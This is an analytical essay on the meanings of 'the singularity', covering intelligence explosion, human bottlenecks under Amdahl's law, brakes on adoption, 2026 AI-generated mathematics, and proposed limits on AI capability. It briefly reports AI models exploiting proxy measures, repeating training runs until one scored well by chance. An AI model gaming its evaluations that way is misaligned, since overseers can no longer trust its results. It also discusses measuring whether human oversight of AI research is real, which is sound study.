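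*Three types of intelligence explosion* compares three loops in which AI could improve AI: through better software, better chip designs, and more chip factories. Delays are shortest in the software loop and longest in the factory loop, so software could improve explosively while factories, farms and hospitals kept changing at their old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a wider effect, in which AI could speed up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. This could well happen, but the existence of superhuman minds wouldn't be enough to guarantee it.

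Like Vinge, Bostrom gave more weight to superintelligence than to the tools it might use. In 1998 he compared two cases. In the first, people have nanotechnology that can build almost anything atom by atom, but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress but no singularity, because human designers would need years to work out what to build. In the second, there is a superintelligence but no nanotechnology. He thought there might still be a singularity, even though the superintelligence couldn't turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

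### More's "The Non-Singular Singularity"

Max More, a philosopher who helped to found the transhumanist movement, had long wanted to separate these ideas. In the interview *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he gave three definitions: a point beyond which prediction is blocked, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and a "surge" in which people become posthuman. Of these, he expected the surge. It would be rapid by historical standards, but nothing would become infinite, and different people could be at different stages at the same time. He thought people would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence, so they could change greatly before any superhuman mind appeared.

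In his August 2025 essay "The Non-Singular Singularity", More says it is important to discuss whether people should expect an intelligence explosion once AI reaches or exceeds the human level. He also asks whether they can do anything to keep change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon.

The industrial revolution shows that technology can accelerate without an intelligence explosion, and *The Age of Em* describes how growth could be fast without a prediction horizon. Sustaining acceleration without an intelligence explosion is harder, because the human population no longer grows fast enough to supply the extra research. AI could do that research, but an AI that is good at research in general will probably be good at AI research too.

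Governments could allow AI to design drugs and materials but forbid it to design other AI. Vinge thought such bans would fail, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning such advances only "assures that someone else will get them first". His argument is weaker if rivals can check on one another, because each then has less reason to fear that the others are cheating.

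One reader of More's essay questioned whether there is any acceleration to maintain. American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1% and 1.7% a year. The reader overstated the case by claiming that any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950 would show a slowdown, since productivity grew faster between 1995 and 2005 than in the decade before, but the long-run comparison is fair. Someone who appears to be More agreed in a reply that there is no trend towards faster economic growth, and pointed out that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break from past trends instead of a smooth curve.

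### How the meanings are related

Few of the meanings strictly imply one another, but many make another likelier:

| Pair | Relation | How one could happen without the other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving machines and accelerating change | Each makes the other likelier | The industrial revolution had no self-improving machines, and slow experiments could hold such machines back |
| Self-improving machines and a prediction horizon | The machines make the horizon likelier, but not the reverse | The machines' gains shrink towards a limit that people can calculate |
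| Self-improving machines and a change in human beings | Each makes the other likelier | The machines improve while people stay as they are |
| Self-improving machines and change too fast to follow | The machines make such change likelier, but not the reverse | Many ordinary inventions arrive together |
| Accelerating change and a prediction horizon | Acceleration makes the horizon somewhat likelier, but not the reverse | Growth is fast but orderly, as in *The Age of Em* |
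| Accelerating change and a change in human beings | Each makes the other likelier | Medicine ends ageing while other technology stagnates |
| Accelerating change and change too fast to follow | Endless acceleration implies it, if human capacity stays fixed | Change also passes the limit by rising steadily |
| A prediction horizon and a change in human beings | Enhanced minds make the horizon likelier for everyone else, but not the reverse | People live much longer but think as before |
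| A prediction horizon and change too fast to follow | Neither makes the other much likelier | One unforeseeable discovery arrives each century, leaving plenty of time to absorb it |
| A change in human beings and change too fast to follow | Enhancement helps those who have it to keep up, and makes it harder for others | People live longer, and the pace of change stays the same |

The last pair is unusual because one kind of singularity could prevent the other. In his reply to More, Kurzweil said that people who enhance themselves will be able to understand changes they couldn't follow today. He thought someone would always be able to understand the changes, though that someone might be a superintelligence.

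If technology follows a growth curve that approaches infinity at a definite date, it changes at an accelerating rate and passes any fixed human limit before that date. Such a curve implies nothing about machines, prediction or human nature, and none of the other meanings of "the singularity" implies that growth will follow one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even an intelligence explosion can't reach infinity on a definite date unless the time each generation takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, suppose a machine doubles its ability in the first month, quadruples it in the second, multiplies it by eight in the third, and so on. This is much faster than exponential growth, but after a year the machine's ability has grown by a factor of about 3 × 10²³, which is still finite.

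A sudden break can also happen without infinity or AI. Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera that links population, technology and natural resources. Growth starts out hyperbolic. If resources run short first, population levels off and then probably falls. If population becomes large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential. The shift from one pattern to another can be very quick, but no quantity becomes infinite.

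### What would count as each kind arriving

Since the meanings can come apart, each needs its own test:

| Kind of singularity | An observation that would count |
|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | One mind outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field |
| Self-improving machines | Over several generations, AI designs successors that are better at designing AI, without help from human researchers |
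| Accelerating change | Doubling times keep getting shorter across many technologies and the world economy |
| A prediction horizon | The best forecasters do no better than chance on broad questions that they used to answer well |
| A growth curve heading for infinity | The growth rate keeps rising in proportion to the size of the quantity |
| A change in human beings | Enhanced people routinely do intellectual work that nobody else can do |
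| Change too fast to follow | Societies use faster procedures and expert help but still make most major decisions too late |

The test for a growth curve can only show that the curve still holds, since the curve must fail before its final date. The test for a prediction horizon should compare forecasts that look equally far ahead. Five-year forecasts made in 2026 may be less accurate than one-year forecasts made in 2020 because they look further ahead.

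### Fast growth as evidence of unpredictability

People who mix the meanings often use evidence for one to support another. A common version of the argument runs:

1. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades.
2. Technology will therefore soon be changing extremely fast.
3. Nobody can therefore predict what will happen after that.

The third step doesn't follow. If a bacterium and its descendants divide every 20 minutes, anyone can calculate in advance that there will be about a billion of them after ten hours. The weather hasn't sped up in a thousand years, but nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day three months from now. Clark came close to this mistake in his lecture to the IMF. Its title places the audience inside an event horizon, but most of his evidence concerned how much AI was achieving and how fast.

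Faster technological progress can shorten how far ahead forecasters can see. Suppose they can see about three doublings of technology ahead. If technology doubles every ten years, they can see 30 years ahead, and if it doubles every year, they can see only three. But that limit stays at three years as long as the doubling time stays at one year, and it approaches zero only if the doubling time does too.

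The commentator Daniel Miessler applies a similar distinction to AI in *What the Singularity Actually Means*. He argues that saying the singularity is close is a claim about forecasting, and that benchmark scores provide almost no evidence for or against it. This is true of the scores alone, but they become evidence when compared with earlier forecasts. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a difficult test. If forecasters had predicted 80% two years before, the score is evidence that they can still predict AI's progress. If they had confidently predicted 40%, it is evidence that they can't.

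## Whether human limits slow change or are left behind

Kurzweil expects technology to outpace anyone whose mind is still purely biological. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, More and Benford expected slow institutions and dependence on everyone else to hold back superhuman minds. Who is right depends on how much of the work still requires people.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect, because the rest takes as long as before. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks relies on the same rule. Let h be the share of the original time that stays at human speed, and let s be how many times faster machines do everything else. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

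1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and people have to do 10 of them. If machines do the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 hours. The whole project then takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster. If people have to do only one hour, the project takes just under two hours, which is about 50 times faster.

| Share of the job at human speed | Machines 100 times faster | Machines 1,000 times faster | Machines infinitely fast |
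|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One tenth | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| One thousandth | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

In the 100-hour project, people's work took up 10% of the time before the machines arrived and 92% afterwards. Using machines that are 1,000 times faster instead of 100 speeds up the project by only another 8%. Keeping the machines at 100 times faster but cutting the human share of the job from a tenth to a hundredth makes the project more than five times faster. Anyone in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to remove people from the process, and that reason gets stronger as machines improve.

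If the share of work that people must do can't fall below a certain level, it sets a ceiling on speed that better machines can't raise. If that share halves every year, the ceiling doubles every year. Hiring more people helps only in part, because ten reviewers can handle ten projects at once, but each project still takes as long as before. This limits progress when every project builds on the last.

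### The case for a brake

#### Kelly's "Thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario from the Singularity Institute in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, couriers deliver it proteins that assemble themselves into nanotechnology.

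Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He thought nobody, however clever, could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and researchers can't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to test the simulation against real cells, which live at their normal speed. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

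The protein step in the scenario has partly come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and far faster. This counts against Kelly's argument, since a calculation replaced many slow experiments. But AlphaFold was trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had taken about fifty years to work out.

Drug trials fit his argument better. Sanders reports that in September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced it had dosed the first patient in a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had created with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. The company expects to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

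Kelly's main example was longevity, where the wait could be much longer. Researchers would have to follow 60-year-olds for decades to show directly that a treatment lets them live ten years longer. They could instead measure something that changes sooner, as they use blood pressure to judge drugs meant to prevent strokes, but first they would have to show that it predicts how long people live.

In these cases, human biology slows research because researchers are studying human bodies. Replacing every scientist with a machine would not shorten the wait. Mathematicians and programmers don't have this problem, so Kelly's argument applies much less to them.

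#### More's "Putting Brakes on the Singularity"

More's "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (June 2025) argues that society would absorb superhuman AI slowly even if the AI arrived quickly. Some of the brakes are economic, because companies can't quickly replace their equipment, contracts and ways of doing business. More gives electrification as an example. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories began to use electric power in the 1880s but didn't see large productivity gains until the 1920s. Owners had first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit.

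Organisational problems also slow change. Software for tracking customers works only if salespeople enter their leads, but a salesperson who expects a colleague to steal a lead has a good reason not to enter it. Better software doesn't solve that problem. Max More adds psychological and cultural resistance, such as distrust of new technology, and regulations that differ from country to country. A superintelligence would have to work through all of these obstacles, because it would join an economy that people already run.

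Max More doubts, as he did in 1998, that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent, since processing information faster doesn't necessarily solve harder problems. He also still expects a surge instead of a singularity. In *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he called the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" because it seems to assume that every technology takes off at the same pace. He also thought a surge might trail off.

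The history of electrification supports More's claim about adoption, but the limits he describes slow change less where newcomers can replace slow organisations. A new company has no old factory to rearrange, and the recent growth in one-person firms suggests that many founders now manage without salespeople. These limits also have little effect on AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory the day training ends, without having to persuade customers to adopt it.

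#### Google DeepMind's code changes

Google DeepMind has published some of the best evidence that people still slow AI research down. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name, found that AI was not significantly speeding up AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts of the work.

The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that by September, AI was completing 91.3% of the company's code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) were fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote core parts.

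The 88% figure counts code changes, not hours, so it isn't the human share in Amdahl's law. Suppose each change used to take an engineer eight hours. If 88% of changes now take half an hour of an engineer's time and the rest take none, the average is 26 minutes, and the work could go up to 18 times as fast. If those changes take four hours each, the limit is 2.3 times as fast. The finding that research as a whole had not sped up is therefore stronger evidence than the 88% figure that human limits slow change.

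That finding may already be out of date. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both can be true if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, keeping the pace steady when it would otherwise have fallen. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed suggests that this difficulty slows progress less there.

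#### arXiv's cap on papers

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI. It reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

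The author cap is a clear case of people slowing the flow of papers because they couldn't handle it. But submissions kept rising, reaching 42,152 in October, a record at the time, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap limits how many papers each person can post, but not how many people post or how fast researchers produce results.

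### The case for being left behind

Mathematics is the clearest example of machines outpacing people. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October published 722 papers covering 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

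People did very little of this work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. Each result averaged about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. All 372 took about 1,100 hours, not counting failed attempts, and many copies of the model running at once could finish the work in an afternoon.

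Mathematicians told Kahn that they might need months or years to understand the papers. A specialist who spent two weeks on each of the 722 papers would need almost 28 years. Specialists can share the reading, but in many areas only a few people know enough to follow a new proof. Kahn found some mathematicians grieving the loss of opportunities for human achievement, while others saw plenty for people to do.

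The next major result arrived only two months later, without being held up by slow human readers. GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match it continuously but not smoothly.

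Mathematics is unusually well suited to fast progress because it needs no patients, factories or regulators. But that progress may leave everyday life much as it was. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October papers. One gives a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

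AI research matters more than other fields because faster progress there could speed them up too. According to CSET, some observers think fully automated AI research is coming, and that it could rapidly speed up progress and make AI harder for people to understand and control. Others see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software. METR did not find an obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which favours the first view.

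*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes what could happen between human limits slowing change and being left behind. AI agents cheaply find the ideas within their reach, like pickers taking the lowest apples first, and people then pursue the harder ones. Research can be largely autonomous and still bring diminishing returns, so people remain worth paying unless AI closes the loop, meaning that people no longer add anything.

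Under Amdahl's law, even a small remaining share of human work limits how much faster a job can go. If people do a thousandth of the job, it can go at most 1,000 times faster, and the human limit disappears only when they do none of it. OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's test both suggest that researchers still do far more than a thousandth of the work.

### Checking, understanding and deciding

People can take part in research by checking whether a result is right, understanding why it is right, or deciding what to do about it. Machines have taken over these jobs to very different degrees.

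#### Checking

In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and about twenty colleagues then spent eleven years, until 2014, writing it out in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

AI now does much of the work of translating proofs into a form that computers can check, which is called "autoformalizing" them. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described how this ability is changing mathematics. Many mathematicians use Lean, a language with a small program that checks that each step follows from the rules. According to GeekRadar, the main result of the December papers on the Poincaré conjecture has a Lean proof, so mathematicians can rely on it long before they understand it.

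People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. If someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, but writes "odd" instead of "prime", Lean would accept a short, correct proof of an obvious fact that isn't the intended result. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

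Comparing statements takes much less time than checking whole proofs. If a referee reads one page of definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument, the human share of the work falls to about a hundredth, and checking can be up to 100 times faster.

Other subjects lack an automatic checker like Lean. Huxiu points out that a computer can judge a game or a proof, but not a scientific breakthrough or a choice between competing values. If developers let AI grade itself by a substitute measure, it may learn to exploit that measure while its real ability gets worse. The models in Epoch AI's test did something similar when they repeated training runs until one scored well by chance.

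#### Understanding

People can use a theorem without understanding it, and machines can build on results that no person has read. Progress can therefore continue without human understanding, as long as people are content to let machines do this work.

Aaronson thinks that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research, but accepts that it won't persuade anyone who is happy to hand understanding over to AI as well.

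For safety, people also need some grasp of a machine's plans and the ideas it is using. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not what the machine will do with that theorem.

#### Deciding

People chose the 4,000 problems, and people at OpenAI decided to publish the answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats choosing which problems are worth working on as the most senior part of research. Making such choices is partly a skill, and AI may become better at it than people.

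Other decisions need people because greater intelligence doesn't give anyone the right to decide for those affected. A machine might judge correctly that a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the people who will bear the risks may still want a say.

Many people can be left behind even when a person makes the decision. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson disagreed and compared the complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all his new identities. But a few people at one company had decided when to transform the field, and most mathematicians learned of it afterwards. Such a decision takes very little time, so it hardly slows change.

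### Altman's proposed limit

People could also slow change deliberately. Altman said in December that governments should limit how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people need to understand what is happening and predict what comes next. "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control," he said, according to Sanders. As a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found the conclusion hard to accept. He also considered such limits more important than giving everyone access to new models before companies use them for automated research.

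A few days earlier, according to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US Congress to impose a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days on newly trained breakthrough models, during which companies could not use them to develop the next generation.

If a company needs three months to develop each generation, a three-month wait between generations would halve its pace, but the gap between machines and people would still grow without limit. Altman's cap would stop the gap from growing once machines reached it. After that, machines could legally improve only as fast as people did, so human limits would set the pace of change.

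The proposal faces several objections:

- Nobody has an agreed scale for the gap. AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a government would have to decide which ones count. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.
- Speed and numbers can defeat understanding without any increase in intelligence. If thousands of copies of a model no cleverer than a good mathematician each wrote a paper a day, people would still fall behind. A cap would have to cover the amount of work as well as its quality.
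- A country that adopted the cap alone might lose its lead to one that didn't, as Vinge argued about bans on automation.
- The cap may be unnecessary for now. Many researchers doubt that a fast takeoff is close, Sanders notes, because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world.
- The people proposing limits have something to gain. Huxiu complains that Altman and Amodei promise investors a saviour and warn Congress about a devil, and that both stories serve their interests. A cap might also protect companies that had already reached it from newer competitors.

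The first two objections are the most serious, because they would apply even if every government cooperated and every company was sincere. The last objection is a reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't show that a cap would fail.

Altman told his interviewers that the limit need not be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter". If he means biological enhancement, Millidge's estimates suggest that it would take at least 40 years. If he means that people will understand more with AI's help, the limit would rise whenever AI improved. A government would then have to tell whether people really understood what the machines were doing or were only repeating what the machines told them.

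### Measurements that would settle the matter

Researchers could find out which side is right, field by field, by measuring how long work waits for people and whether the waiting makes any difference:

| Measurement | Result if human limits are a brake | Result if people are left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a project's total time spent on human work or waiting for it | Stays high, and the project speeds up little | Falls towards zero, and the project keeps getting faster |
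| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Most, even if reviewing takes a long time | Few, because reviewers approve what they can't follow |
| Results that people have not yet understood | New results slow down until people catch up | The backlog grows, and new results keep coming |
| Time from an invention to its widespread use | Stays long even when inventing takes less time | Falls along with the time needed to invent |

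Companies could supply much of the first measurement. OpenAI already tracks how its researchers divide their time, how much they use agents and how many experiments they run. It would also have to publish how long each project waits for someone to read a result or approve the next step. Outsiders would need to see the underlying records too. At Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it had to redact had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine the evidence.

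If people approve every machine proposal within seconds, a company can truthfully report that a person reviewed each one, even though the reviews change nothing. To test whether human involvement is real, testers could plant known errors in a small share of the proposals without telling the reviewers which ones. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors in 2027 and 30% in 2029, they would be losing their ability to follow the work, even if the company's procedures hadn't changed.

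An experiment could measure how much human approval slows research. A laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to two groups, with a person approving every stage in the first and only the final result in the second. If the second group finished ten times faster with no more errors, human approval would be causing most of the delay, and the laboratory would have good reason to remove the extra approvals. If both groups took about the same time, the delay would come from computing, materials or living cells, and removing people would gain little. If the second group finished faster but made more serious mistakes, people would be slowing the work for a good reason.
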